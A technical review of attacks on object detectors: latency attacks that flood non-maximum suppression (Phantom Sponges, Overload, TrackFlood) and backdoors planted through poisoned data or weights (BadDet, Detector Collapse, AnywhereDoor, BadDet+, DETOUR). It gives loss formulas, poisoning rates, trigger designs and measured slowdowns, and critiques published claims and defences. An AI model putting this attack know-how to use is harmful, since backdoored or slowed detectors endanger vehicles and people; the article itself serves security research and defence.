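Latency attacks increase the time a detector needs for each image, so even correct boxes can arrive too late to be of much use to a braking system. Most of these attacks target non-maximum suppression (NMS), the step that deletes duplicate boxes. The network is a poor target because it does about the same amount of arithmetic on every image of a given size. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) first tried to slow down YOLO's network by making more of its internal values non-zero, which increases processing time on chips that skip zeros. This failed because most of those values are already non-zero on ordinary images.

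### Why NMS can take so long

In each round, NMS compares the highest-scoring box with all the boxes still on the list. In the worst case no two boxes overlap enough for a deletion, so each round removes only the box it has just accepted. With $n$ candidates, the number of comparisons is

$$(n-1)+(n-2)+\dots+1=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

For 100 candidates, that is 4,950 comparisons. A YOLOv5 model with a 640-pixel input produces 25,200 candidates, three for every cell of an 80 by 80, a 40 by 40 and a 20 by 20 grid. If all of them pass the confidence threshold, NMS may need 317,507,400 comparisons. As the formula shows, the worst case grows with the square of $n$, although Shapira and colleagues call it factorial.

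Graphics cards usually calculate all the overlaps first and delete boxes afterwards, so even duplicates that NMS later discards cost time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, timed NMS on artificial boxes and fitted

$$T\approx s\,(n^2+mn)$$

where $m$ is the number of boxes that survive and $s$ depends on the hardware. If every box survives, the time is only about twice what it is when nearly all are deleted. Adding candidates raised it by up to 20 times. Below a certain number of candidates, fixed overheads dominate and the time hardly changes.

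The hardware determines which part of the work becomes the bottleneck. According to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, small embedded graphics chips run out of computing power, while desktop cards spend most of the time moving data between the graphics card and the processor. They model NMS time as a quadratic term for the comparisons and a linear term for the transfers, and require the sum to fit into the time left after the network has run:

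$$\frac{\alpha n^2}{S}+\frac{\beta n}{B}<T-T_{\text{network}}$$

$S$ is the speed of the overlap calculation, $B$ the memory bandwidth, $T$ the deadline, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. Solving for $n$ gives the number of candidates a device can afford:

$$n<\frac{S}{2\alpha}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\beta^2}{B^2}+\frac{4\alpha}{S}\,(T-T_{\text{network}})}-\frac{\beta}{B}\right)$$

The version printed in the paper has a minus sign under the root and lacks the last term. It can't be right, because it would allow fewer candidates when more time is available.

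### Flooding the list of candidates

According to Winter and colleagues, the 2021 attack Daedalus shrinks the predicted boxes until they no longer overlap, so NMS can't delete them and the output fills with false detections. It was not designed to cause delay. Its perturbation must be computed separately for each image, although the attack has also been demonstrated with printed posters.

Phantom Sponges uses a similar flood to cause delay, with a single perturbation that works on a whole video stream. Shapira and colleagues compute it by gradient steps on many training images, minimizing

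$$\lambda_1\,\ell_{\text{objects}}+\lambda_2\,\ell_{\text{area}}+\lambda_3\,\ell_{\text{IoU}},\qquad \lambda_3=1-\lambda_1$$

The first term measures how far the rejected candidates are below the confidence threshold, so reducing it sends more of them to NMS. The second is the average area of the boxes that reach NMS. The third is small when every object detected in the clean image still has a closely matching box in the attacked one. When the third term has enough weight, the phantom boxes gather at the sides of driving images, where there are usually few real objects.

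Some implementations of non-maximum suppression (NMS) compare only boxes of the same class. With these, phantom boxes spread over many classes would cause far fewer comparisons, so the attack gives them all the same label, such as "car".

Preserving the real detections makes the attack much weaker. On driving photographs, NMS took 2.2 ms to process the roughly 80 candidates from a clean image. With a perturbation that kept 77% of the original detections, it received 9,000 candidates and took 13 ms. With one that ignored the original detections and kept only 18% of them, it received 19,200 and took 37.1 ms. Shapira and colleagues used this stronger perturbation for their video test, so their largest delay comes from an attack that would be hard for an operator to miss. The weaker perturbation still adds phantom boxes to the output, so a monitor that counts boxes would detect it, though one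 that only checks whether known objects are still there might miss it.

Overload, by Chen and colleagues, is a simpler attack that only raises confidence scores. It drops the terms for box area and overlap because surviving boxes at most double the delay. Chen and colleagues divide the image into a grid and weaken the attack in cells that are already full of boxes or where no more will appear. On YOLOv5s, this produced more than 20,000 candidate boxes for over 90% of images.

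### Measured delays

The table gives the combined time per image for the network and NMS, in milliseconds. The Jetson devices are small computers for robots and cameras. Chen and colleagues processed one image at a time at 640 by 640 pixels, and their time under attack is calculated from the 13-fold slowdown they report. All rows except the first use TensorRT, NVIDIA's format for fast deployment.

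| Detector | Attack | Hardware | Clean | Attacked | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | Phantom Sponges | Quadro T1000 | 24.7 | 62.2 | Shapira and colleagues |
| YOLOv5s | Overload | Jetson NX | 16.4 | about 213 | Chen and colleagues |
| YOLOv5s | Overload | Jetson Xavier NX | 30.8 | 418.5 | Wang and colleagues |
| YOLOv5s | Overload | Jetson Orin NX | 19.2 | 87.7 | Wang and colleagues |
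| YOLOv5s | Overload | RTX 4070 Ti Super | 6.3 | 28.6 | Wang and colleagues |
| YOLOv8s | Overload | Jetson Xavier NX | 42.2 | 45.7 | Wang and colleagues |
| YOLOv8s | Overload | Jetson Orin NX | 18.2 | 21.7 | Wang and colleagues |
| YOLOv8s | Overload | RTX 4070 Ti Super | 2.9 | 4.0 | Wang and colleagues |

While the detector spends 213 ms on one image, a camera running at 30 frames per second delivers about six more. The system has to drop frames or fall further and further behind. In a shared service, other customers' images also wait in the queue.

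Shapira and colleagues describe their video result as a 251% increase, but the time rose from 12.3 to 31 seconds, which is 2.5 times the original and an increase of about 150%.

On the Xavier NX, Overload adds 388 ms to YOLOv5s but only 3.5 ms to YOLOv8s. YOLOv8s has a third as many candidates (8,400), so its worst case is about 35 million comparisons, one ninth of YOLOv5s's. That can't fully explain the difference in added time, which is more than 100 times. Overload probably also pushes far fewer of YOLOv8s's candidates over the threshold. If so, a loss better suited to YOLOv8 might slow it down more.

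These attacks also depend on knowing the detector. A Phantom Sponges perturbation made using YOLOv5s left YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 with ten candidates or fewer and did not slow them. A perturbation trained on all three models at once gave each more than 11,000 candidates. *Steal Now and Attack Later*, a black-box method, created ghost objects in several detectors and in Google's commercial image service, but its results do not include the delay on the service's hardware.

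*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes EVADE, an independent re-test of Daedalus, Phantom Sponges, Overload and a successor to Phantom Sponges on 15 YOLO models. The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or model sizes, and the universal perturbations failed even when moved between driving datasets. EVADE concludes that no attack could push NMS past a budget of 100 to 500 ms when NMS runs on a GPU.

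That conclusion comes from timing NMS on artificial boxes. It is hard to reconcile with the 418.5 ms on the Xavier NX, unless the device or the share of NMS run on the CPU explains the difference. The time budget is also generous, since a system handling 30 frames per second has only 33 ms for each. EVADE's evidence on transfer is more convincing because it comes from running the actual attacks.

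### Detectors without NMS, and the trackers behind them

Several released detectors avoid the NMS step altogether:

| Detector | Candidates at 640 pixels | NMS |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 25,200 | Yes |
| YOLOv8 | 8,400 | Yes |
| YOLOv10 | 8,400 | No, with its one-to-one head |
| YOLO26 | 8,400 | Not by default, but the optional dense head needs it |
| DETR | 100 | No |
| RT-DETR | 300 | No |

*Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) also covers a YOLO27. For any new version, the head in the exported file matters more than the version number.

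Wang and colleagues timed DETR and RT-DETR, without attacking them, on images tiled with up to 100 copies of an object and found almost no change. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) attacked RT-DETR, YOLOv10 and YOLO26 using each detector's own weights, and the detection time stayed within 1% of normal.

Many systems pass the detector's boxes to a tracker, which follows each object from frame to frame. The tracker compares every new box with every object it is already following, so false boxes slow it down. Unmatched boxes can also start false tracks that persist for many frames, adding more comparisons in each one.

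SlowTrack had already attacked trackers that use the output of NMS-based detectors. The paper reports that the attack made the tracking stage 454 times slower and the whole camera pipeline 28 times slower, and that simulated vehicles crashed in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks. The survey by Gu and colleagues cites a later measurement on a Jetson AGX Orin, in which tracking time rose from 3.27 to 139.9 ms, a factor of 43, and the tracker's accuracy score fell from 57.2 to 1.1.

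TrackFlood raises the scores of many candidates and spreads the phantoms across the image so that each starts its own track. The next table shows how many times longer detection and tracking together took on the Jetson AGX Orin. The tests used driving videos, with one fixed perturbation for each detector and budget. The last column shows the share of frames that missed a 33 ms deadline at the larger budget.

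| Detector | Tracker | Budget 8/255 | Budget 32/255 | Missed at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10-n | ByteTrack | 1.47 | 6.90 | 62% |
| YOLOv10-n | OC-SORT | 2.11 | 13.54 | 100% |
| YOLO26-n | ByteTrack | 1.18 | 3.10 | 0% |
| YOLO26-n | OC-SORT | 1.37 | 5.09 | 72% |
| RT-DETR-l | ByteTrack | 1.09 | 1.90 | 26% |
| RT-DETR-l | OC-SORT | 1.11 | 2.19 | 78% |

None of these combinations missed a deadline with the smaller budget. Small differences between the rows mean little, because the figure for RT-DETR with ByteTrack at 8/255 varied from 1.05 to 1.22 between runs. Removing NMS therefore looks like a real improvement, although a visible perturbation can still overload a tracker.

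SlowPerception and DetStorm are physical versions of these attacks that project light patterns into the scene. SlowPerception reports an average delay of 2.5 seconds, and DetStorm reports delays of up to 8.1 seconds. Neither result comes from a full road test.

### What the defences cost

Capping the number of candidates that enter NMS limits how much work it does. With a cap of 1,000 candidates, NMS makes at most 499,500 comparisons, about 1/636 of YOLOv5's worst case. Ultralytics' default cap of 30,000 has no effect at 640 pixels because YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 both produce fewer candidates than that. At 1,280 pixels, both produce four times as many, and the cap can take effect.

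A better-known setting, `max_det`, limits the output to 300 boxes by default, but Ultralytics applies it after NMS. EVADE reduced it to 10 and found that the number of boxes output under attack fell to between 6 and 8. The lower limit protects whatever receives the boxes, but the box count does not measure how long NMS took.

A low cap on the number of candidates passed to NMS can remove real objects in a crowded scene. It may also let an attacker make the detector miss real objects, since NMS keeps the highest-scoring candidates and phantoms with higher scores would displace real objects. Shapira and colleagues raise this concern but did not test an attack designed around a cap.

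They also reject time limits, for a similar reason. Stopping NMS after a fixed time keeps the system on schedule, but the interrupted frames have no usable detections, and a car that loses its detections every few frames is still in danger. They offer no experiment to support this. The argument is less persuasive for a web service, which can reject one customer's slow image and keep serving the others.

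Raising the confidence threshold is easy to try, but it makes the detector miss faint objects. It might work against an existing Phantom Sponges perturbation, because the attack's loss stops raising a candidate's confidence once it passes the threshold. An attacker who knew the new threshold could recompute the perturbation. SlowTrack reports that a higher threshold did not stop its attack and made the detector miss more real objects.

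Wang and colleagues instead train the detector to ignore phantom objects. Their method, Underload, alters the background of training images to raise the objectness loss, so the detector learns to keep treating those areas as empty. On the Jetson Orin NX, the hardened YOLOv5s took 19.9 ms under Overload, the same as on clean images. Its clean mAP fell modestly on PASCAL VOC, from 73.3 to 68.9, but on driving images it fell from 50.7 to 34.6, a loss few developers of a driving system would accept. The tests used Daedalus, Phantom Sponges and Overload without adapting any of them to the defence.

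In the TrackFlood experiments, Gu and colleagues capped the number of boxes per frame that the detector could pass to the tracker. A cap of ten reduced RT-DETR's slowdown from 8% to 1% but discarded 58% of its detections on clean images, which is too great a loss to justify at this attack strength. A cap of 40 kept 97% of the detections and reduced the slowdown only to 7%, but it would still limit a larger flood. Gu and colleagues did not test the cap against an attacker who knew of it, and they note that such an attacker could try to make phantom boxes outrank those of real objects.

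## Backdoors planted in detector weights or training data

A team that downloads a detector usually tests it on clean images, but this won't reveal a well-made backdoor. The detector finds cars and people normally until the trigger, a pattern or object chosen by the attacker, comes into view. The trigger can be a blue square or a coffee mug, because the attacker has trained the model to react to it. An adversarial patch has to exploit weaknesses left by ordinary training, so the attacker has little choice over how it looks.

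### How a backdoor gets in

Some attackers only touch the data. Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, assume that someone alters a small share of a dataset's images and labels, publishes the result and has no part in the training. For each chosen image $x$, the attacker blends in a trigger $t$:

$$x'=\alpha\otimes t+(1-\alpha)\otimes x$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the trigger's opacity at each pixel, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (fully opaque). The attacker also edits the image's list of boxes. The poisoning rate is the share of images altered this way. The victim then trains as usual, and because the loss compares predictions with the edited boxes, training links the trigger to the wrong answer.

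An attacker who runs the training can also add terms to the loss or optimize the trigger and the weights together. Companies that outsource their training are exposed to this, as is anyone who downloads a checkpoint from a stranger.

An attacker can add a backdoor to an existing detector instead of training one from scratch. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) starts from public COCO checkpoints and fine-tunes them on poisoned images at a tenth of the usual learning rate. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) planted a backdoor in 26 minutes on one RTX 4090 gaming card, 11 seconds longer than the same training took on clean data. The attacker can then upload the file as an improved or converted version of a well-known detector.

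### Four edits to one annotation

Chan and colleagues define four goals, and each needs a different edit. The example here is a made-up 640-by-480-pixel photograph of a car, a dog and a person. The trigger is a 30-pixel square, and the attacker's target class is "person". Each pair of coordinates gives a box's top-left and bottom-right corners.

| Goal | Where the trigger goes | Boxes after the edit |
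|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | Nowhere | car (100, 200)–(300, 320); dog (340, 260)–(390, 320); person (420, 150)–(480, 330) |
| Invented object | A random spot, here (500, 60) | The three clean boxes, plus person (485, 15)–(545, 135) |
| Changed label near the trigger | Top-left corners of the car and the dog | person (100, 200)–(300, 320); person (340, 260)–(390, 320); person (420, 150)–(480, 330) |
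| Changed labels across the image | Top-left corner of the image | The same three "person" boxes |
| Vanished object | Top-left corner of the person | car (100, 200)–(300, 320); dog (340, 260)–(390, 320) |

The two label-changing attacks produce identical boxes and differ only in the number and position of their triggers. The detector learns from these differences whether a trigger affects one object or every object in view.

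Chan and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 on PASCAL VOC and COCO and reported high success rates on both. They measured success by the detector's average precision for the target class on triggered images, which should be high against the attacker's edited boxes and low against the true ones. Dunnett and colleagues later found that such scores can make a failed attack look successful.

### Detector Collapse: wrecking the whole output

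Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Detector Collapse*, aim to make the detector useless whenever the trigger is anywhere in the scene. Their attacker controls the training, adds triggers to a small share of the images and leaves all the labels alone. The malicious behaviour comes from a second loss:

$$\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)}\left[\alpha_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{poi}}\big(F_\theta(x'),y\big)+\alpha_2\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x),y\big)\right]$$

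$F_\theta$ is the detector, $x'$ is the image with the trigger, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary detection loss. Because the two goals conflict, an algorithm keeps adjusting the weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ so that neither goal dominates.

The poisoned loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{poi}}$ has two versions, Sponge and Blinding. Sponge floods the output with false boxes. It raises confidence scores and shrinks the boxes, as the latency attack Phantom Sponges does, but it alters the weights instead of the image, so an attacker in front of the camera only has to show the trigger. Blinding pushes every region towards "background" and spreads the class scores evenly, so nothing passes the threshold.

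Zhang and colleagues report that the attack destroys about 99.9% of Faster R-CNN's performance on VOC. However, their printed formula for the class scores can't be right. It minimizes $-\log(1-b_c)$, where $b_c$ is a box's class probability. This term grows with $b_c$, so minimizing it would lower the scores they want to raise. The mistake is probably only in the paper, but anyone who reimplements the attack from the text will get a weaker one.

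Attacks on the whole scene are also hard to defend against. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* that scanners built to find a local trigger and one affected class fail against one such attack, Detector Collapse.

### AnywhereDoor: choosing the error later

In the attacks so far, the attacker decides before training which error the backdoor will cause. With *AnywhereDoor*, Lu, Shan and colleagues (2025) let the attacker choose the error when submitting an image. The attacker can remove all objects or one class, change all labels or turn one class into another, or add false boxes. The researchers count 384 possible choices for VOC's 20 classes and 6,324 for COCO's 80.

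A detector can't memorize thousands of separate triggers, so Lu and colleagues train a small trigger generator along with it. The generator takes two lists of zeros and ones, one marking the classes to remove and the other the classes to create. Turning people into cars, for example, means removing "person" and creating "car". The generator makes one pattern for each list and adds the two to produce a tile of 30 by 30 pixels, which the attack repeats across the whole image so that every region contains it.

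The attacker controls training and poisons half the images in every batch. The table shows clean mAP, averaged over IoU thresholds, and success rates in percent.

| Dataset and detector | mAP, no backdoor | mAP, backdoor | Remove all | Remove one class | Change all labels | Change one class | Add boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 53.1 | 97.5 | 86.2 | 97.8 | 80.6 | 88.8 |
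| VOC, DETR | 63.9 | 61.0 | 96.6 | 91.1 | 99.6 | 83.0 | 98.3 |
| VOC, YOLOv3 | 40.0 | 38.1 | 99.9 | 97.5 | 95.6 | 52.2 | 50.7 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 31.9 | 29.2 | 97.1 | 54.1 | 98.9 | 58.0 | 98.1 |
| COCO, DETR | 25.2 | 22.0 | 94.9 | 55.5 | 98.6 | 59.6 | 99.3 |
| COCO, YOLOv3 | 27.3 | 26.1 | 96.5 | 54.7 | 79.6 | 31.4 | 49.0 |

The broad attacks nearly always work, while the precise ones fail about half the time on COCO. Some of these figures are less impressive than they look. An attack that adds boxes counts as a success if one extra box appears anywhere in the image. Lu and colleagues write that the figures for changing one class cover hundreds of combinations, but according to their appendix they used only five classes, which allow at most 20 ordered pairs.

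The backdoor reduces clean accuracy by only one to three points. However, even without the backdoor, the DETR scores only 25.2 on COCO, far below the 42.0 that detrex lists for the public checkpoint, probably because Lu and colleagues shrank the images to 500 by 300 pixels. They don't show that the backdoor would reduce accuracy as little in a DETR that performs as well as the public checkpoint.

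The trigger changes colour values by up to 5% across the whole picture, so it suits an attacker who uploads images to a web service but not one who stands in front of a camera.

### BadDet+: what the earlier success rates missed

Dunnett and colleagues re-tested several attacks and found many of them weaker than their published scores suggest. With BadDet, for example, the detector often returns two boxes for one object. When the attack is meant to make a car register as a person, it adds a "person" box but leaves the "car" box in place. BadDet's success rate counts this as a full success, although a braking system would still detect the car.

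The usual score for vanishing attacks is mAP on triggered images, which can also fall for reasons unrelated to vanishing. An earlier attack called UBA teaches the detector to give triggered objects boxes of zero height and width. On Faster R-CNN, it reduces mAP to 3.75, although only 44% of the objects disappear. Duplicate and misplaced boxes cause much of the drop.

Trigger size also affects how well a backdoor works. Align, an attack that adds triggers to image backgrounds without editing any labels, makes 62% of objects vanish from Faster R-CNN's output when the test trigger has the same fixed size as in training. When the trigger scales with the object, as it would in a real scene, the rate drops to 38%.

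Dunnett and colleagues therefore score each object separately. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered objects that vanish or, in relabelling attacks, gain a box with the target label. For relabelling, they also measure the true detection rate (TDR), the share of triggered objects that the detector still finds under their original label. A good relabelling attack has a high ASR and a low TDR.

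They also change the training loss. For every triggered object $i$ with true class $y_i$, their method looks at each predicted box $j$ that overlaps it by more than a set IoU, and penalizes the score $z_{j,y_i}$ that the box gives to the true class:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}-\log\left[1-\sigma(z_{j,y_i}-\tau)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ maps a raw score to the range from 0 to 1, $\tau$ is a threshold and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\tau=0$, a raw score of 2.2 (a confidence of 0.90) gives a penalty of 2.3, while a score of −2.2 gives only 0.1. Training therefore strongly discourages confident correct answers on triggered objects and has little effect on scores that are already low. The ordinary loss then teaches the detector to predict whatever the edited labels contain, either the attacker's class or background, so one method covers both relabelling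 and vanishing.

The attacker has to control the training, and Dunnett and colleagues poison half of the images, with one triggered object in each. The trigger is a blue square, a tenth as wide as the object's shorter side. On COCO, with all values in percent except mAP:

| Detector (mAP without backdoor) | Attack | Clean mAP | ASR | TDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS (39.2) | BadDet, relabel | 36.1 | 99.5 | 75.9 |
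| | BadDet+, relabel | 38.2 | 99.3 | 2.8 |
| | BadDet+, vanish | 38.0 | 97.0 | – |
| Faster R-CNN (37.0) | BadDet, relabel | 35.0 | 99.5 | 44.7 |
| | BadDet+, relabel | 36.2 | 99.5 | 3.2 |
| | BadDet+, vanish | 36.1 | 98.5 | – |
| DINO (50.4) | BadDet, relabel | 46.1 | 99.3 | 58.3 |
| | BadDet+, relabel | 44.7 | 97.3 | 1.5 |
| | BadDet+, vanish | 44.4 | 97.6 | – |

BadDet matches BadDet+ on ASR, but its TDR shows that FCOS still recognizes three quarters of the triggered objects correctly. Both attacks substantially reduce DINO's accuracy on clean images. BadDet+ lowers its clean mAP by about six points, which a buyer could notice by running the standard COCO test and comparing the result with the published score.

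Dunnett and colleagues conclude that data poisoning alone can't reliably make objects vanish. They reason that every image has so many background boxes that a few triggered objects relabelled as background contribute little to the gradient. Their results include an exception, a traffic-sign dataset on which deleting the boxes of triggered signs made 94% of them vanish from DINO's output, while clean mAP fell only from 59.3 to 56.3. They also find that relabelling works through poisoned data alone on DINO and YOLOv5, but only when the attacker poisons more than half of the images. An attacker who publishes a whole dataset could do that, but not one who contributes a few hundred photographs.

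### DETOUR: a trigger that works anywhere in the picture

A detector trained with a trigger in one corner may ignore it elsewhere. Liu and colleagues measured this on DETR by moving the trigger across the image in steps of 50 pixels, 144 positions in all, and averaging the success rates. They call the average the trigger radiating effect (TRE):

$$\mathrm{TRE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{ASR}_i$$

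In DETOUR, the attacker is a malicious model provider who controls the whole training run. The trigger is a mug, photographed from many sides. In each round of training, the attack picks a view of the mug, resizes it and pastes it at random positions. The poisoning rate is 30% for relabelling and 70% for vanishing. The table compares DETOUR with BadNets, an older attack that always trains with the trigger in the same place. All triggers measure 50 by 50 pixels. The clean DETR scores 72.2 at an IoU of 0.5.

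| Goal | Clean mAP, DETOUR | BadNets, trained corner | BadNets, TRE | DETOUR, same corner | DETOUR, TRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objects become "person" | 70.2 | 85.2 | 4.5 | 84.7 | 82.6 |
| Every label shifts to the next class | 70.0 | 84.8 | 7.3 | 83.1 | 79.1 |
| Invented objects, chosen class | 72.2 | 100 | 27.4 | 100 | 99.6 |
| Invented objects, any class | 64.4 | 100 | 58.3 | 99.7 | 96.9 |
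| All objects vanish | 71.1 | 96.7 | 16.2 | 97.7 | 90.6 |
| One class vanishes | 71.7 | 99.6 | 9.7 | 99.8 | 99.4 |

Varying the position in training clearly works. The claim that DETOUR is 36.62% more effective in the default setting is less convincing. That number is its lead over the average of three older attacks, two of which use patterns designed to cover the whole image and do badly when squeezed into a corner. The third, BadNets, does as well as DETOUR in that setting (94.4% against 94.2% on average). Liu and colleagues didn't compare DETOUR with Detector Collapse, AnywhereDoor or BadDet+.

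The relabelling figures also can't be compared with those for BadDet+. Liu and colleagues count an image as a success if at least one object in it gets the wrong label, while Dunnett and colleagues count every object.

Liu and colleagues name COCO as their dataset, but their results most likely come from VOC, which has fewer classes and is easier. Their class names include "aeroplane" and "motorbike", which are the names VOC uses. Their clean DETR also scores 53.8 averaged over IoU thresholds, nearly 12 points higher than the public DETR of the same design scores on COCO.

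### Real objects as triggers

Physical triggers have the same problems in front of a camera as printed patches. Dunnett and colleagues cite a finding by Doan and colleagues that backdoors trained on digital triggers worked much less well with physical ones. To measure the gap, Dunnett and colleagues trained detectors on street photographs from the Mapillary traffic-sign dataset with digital blue squares added, then tested them on photographs of real signs with physical triggers attached. The table shows the percentage of triggered signs that went undetected.

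| Detector | BadDet+, digital | BadDet+, real | Deleted boxes only, digital | Deleted boxes only, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.8 | 59.6 | 59.0 | 14.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.9 | 62.0 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| DINO | 97.8 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 70.3 |
| YOLOv5 | 93.0 | 65.6 | 65.1 | 35.5 |

The share of signs that BadDet+ hides falls by 13 to 34 points with real triggers but stays above half. These rates include signs that the detector would have missed without a trigger, but such misses must be rare for Faster R-CNN, because the weaker attack hides only 0.5% of the signs.

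Real triggers weaken relabelling attacks in a different way, because the detector more often reports the correct label as well. On FCOS, 85% of the signs with real triggers get the attacker's label, but 44% also keep the correct one, up from 7% with digital triggers. The vehicle's response then depends on how its software handles two conflicting boxes around one sign.

The trigger's colour hardly matters. Green, red, yellow and multicoloured squares all had higher success rates than the blue one in digital tests on FCOS and DINO, so a defender can't expect a trigger to look unusual.

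Distance is probably the harder problem for an attacker. A trigger that spans 50 pixels at 2 m spans only 10 pixels at 10 m. Liu and colleagues trained DETR with a 50-pixel trigger in a fixed corner. The success rate then fell from 87% to about 70% when they doubled the trigger's size, and to below 10% when they shrank it to 10 pixels.

BadDet+ scales its trigger with the object but discards any trigger smaller than 4 pixels, so it never trains on objects less than 40 pixels across. With a 60-degree lens and an image 640 pixels wide, a 60 cm traffic sign falls below that size beyond about 8 m. A car needs to read signs from much further away, and it's unclear whether the backdoor would work at those distances.

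DETOUR's random resizing and many views of the mug should help the backdoor work at different distances and angles. However, its final tests use only 50- and 70-pixel triggers, a size difference equivalent to moving the mug about 1.4 times closer. Liu and colleagues write that cameras can reliably activate the backdoor, but they tested this by pasting photographs of the mug into existing images. Neither they nor Dunnett and colleagues report success rates by measured distance or viewing angle.

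Using ordinary objects as triggers is an older idea. *Dangerous Cloaking* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied natural triggers against detectors in the physical world, and Dunnett and colleagues describe later work by the same group that uses a particular T-shirt as the trigger for hiding a person. Zhang and colleagues use objects such as a basketball and vary the trigger's appearance during training, because they found that triggers with a fixed appearance rarely worked in real scenes. Anyone who happens to carry a basketball could set off the backdoor and expose it, which is presumably why Zhang and colleagues recommend a rare object.

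### Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor

Many teams fine-tune a downloaded checkpoint, but most of the evidence suggests that this does not erase backdoors. Chan and colleagues report that fine-tuning on another clean dataset did not remove theirs. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored Faster R-CNN on clean data, and the attack's success rate fell only from 97.5% to 95.5% for removing all objects and from 80.6% to 69.6% for turning one class into another.

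Dunnett and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored detectors on 50 or 100 clean traffic-sign images, about 2% or 4% of the training set. In most cases, the BadDet+ trigger still hid more than 40% of the signs. Among backdoors that relabel signs instead of hiding them, the older BadDet generally survived better than BadDet+. These results apply more to a small team than to a company with thousands of its own images, which would fine-tune for longer and might weaken the backdoor further.

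A simplified model suggests why clean data does so little. In their theoretical analysis, Dunnett and colleagues split the features of a triggered object into a normal part $h$ and a trigger part $t$, so that a class with weights $w$ gets the score $w\cdot(h+t)$. The backdoor sits in the product $w\cdot t$. Clean images contain no trigger, so a fine-tuning step with learning rate $\eta$ moves $w$ only along $h$, and the backdoor changes by

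$$\Delta(w\cdot t)=-\eta\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z}\,(h\cdot t)$$

If the trigger's features do not overlap with normal ones, $h\cdot t$ is zero and fine-tuning leaves the backdoor unchanged. In a real network the two overlap somewhat and fine-tuning also changes the backbone, which fits the partial declines in the experiments.

These experiments all used detectors that kept all or most of their classes. Chan and colleagues worked with VOC and COCO, which have VOC's 20 classes in common, and the other two groups fine-tuned on images similar to those in the original training. A team that fine-tunes a COCO checkpoint to find weld defects has new classes, so it normally replaces the layer that assigns labels. This removes the old $w$, so a backdoor that makes the detector label cars as people probably no longer has a target class.

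Backdoors that make a detector miss objects or report nonexistent ones may be more durable. Teams that replace the label layer of Faster R-CNN often keep its region proposal network, which Detector Collapse attacks directly. If the trigger still makes every region look like background, the new label layer has nothing to classify. None of these groups tested this, although it would take little compute to plant the backdoor, replace the label layer, fine-tune on unrelated classes and show the trigger again.

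### Backdoors in backbones and prompts

An attacker could also poison the backbone before anyone has built a detector on it. Self-supervised pre-training, in which a network learns from unlabelled images, is a natural target because it draws on huge collections that nobody checks by hand. Without labels to edit, the attacker would work on the features $f$, training them so that

$$f(x')\approx f(r)\quad\text{while}\quad f(x)\approx f_{\text{clean}}(x)$$

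where $x'$ is an image with the trigger and $r$ is a picture of, say, a person. Any label layer that later learns to recognize people from these features should then also respond to the trigger, even though the attacker never saw that layer. Lu and colleagues list one such attack on detectors, SSL-OTA (2023), among those that mislabel objects. Their own attack, like BadDet+ and DETOUR, poisons the complete detector, so its results can't show how well a backdoor in the backbone alone would survive the training of a detector around it.

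Open-vocabulary detectors create a different opening. Instead of fine-tuning the whole of Grounding DINO, a team can freeze it and train only a short list of numbers that it feeds in with the text, which is called prompt tuning. The resulting file is small and easy to share. Roughly speaking, the detector scores a region by the product of its image features $v$ and the text features $u$, so a trigger changes the score by

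$$\Delta s=u\cdot\big(v(x')-v(x)\big)$$

An attacker who trains the prompt on poisoned images can steer $u$ so that this change is large and negative for the trigger, which makes the detector miss the object. The detector's weights don't change, so a checksum of the official checkpoint would still match. It is unclear how well this works in practice, because BadDet, AnywhereDoor, BadDet+ and DETOUR were all tested on detectors with a fixed list of classes.

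### Evidence of real cases

These success rates all come from detectors that researchers backdoored themselves. Lu, Dunnett, Liu and their colleagues justify their threat models by pointing to outsourced training and downloaded weights, but none of them cites a backdoored detector found in public use. The experiments show that an uploader could plant a backdoor with few resources, but they do not measure how many public checkpoints contain one.

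A lack of known cases would be only weak evidence that backdoors are rare, because a backdoored detector passes normal tests and its owner may never encounter the trigger. Even after an accident, investigators would see that the detector missed a pedestrian, which clean detectors also do. However, an attacker who wants to hide from cameras has to get a particular organization to adopt a particular file, and then wait. For many attackers, putting malicious code in the download is quicker.

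## Finding and removing a backdoor in a downloaded detector

Nobody can test a downloaded detector against every possible trigger, so backdoor scanners look for traces that malicious training leaves in a model. Researchers developed most of the basic techniques for image classifiers, which give one label per image, and these techniques work badly on detectors.

### Why scanners for classifiers do not carry over

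Neural Cleanse, a well-known scanner for classifiers, searches for the trigger directly. For each label, it uses gradient steps to find the smallest pattern that, when added to a set of clean images, makes the classifier give them all that label. A planted trigger is a shortcut to one label, so the scanner flags the classifier if one label needs a much smaller pattern than the rest.

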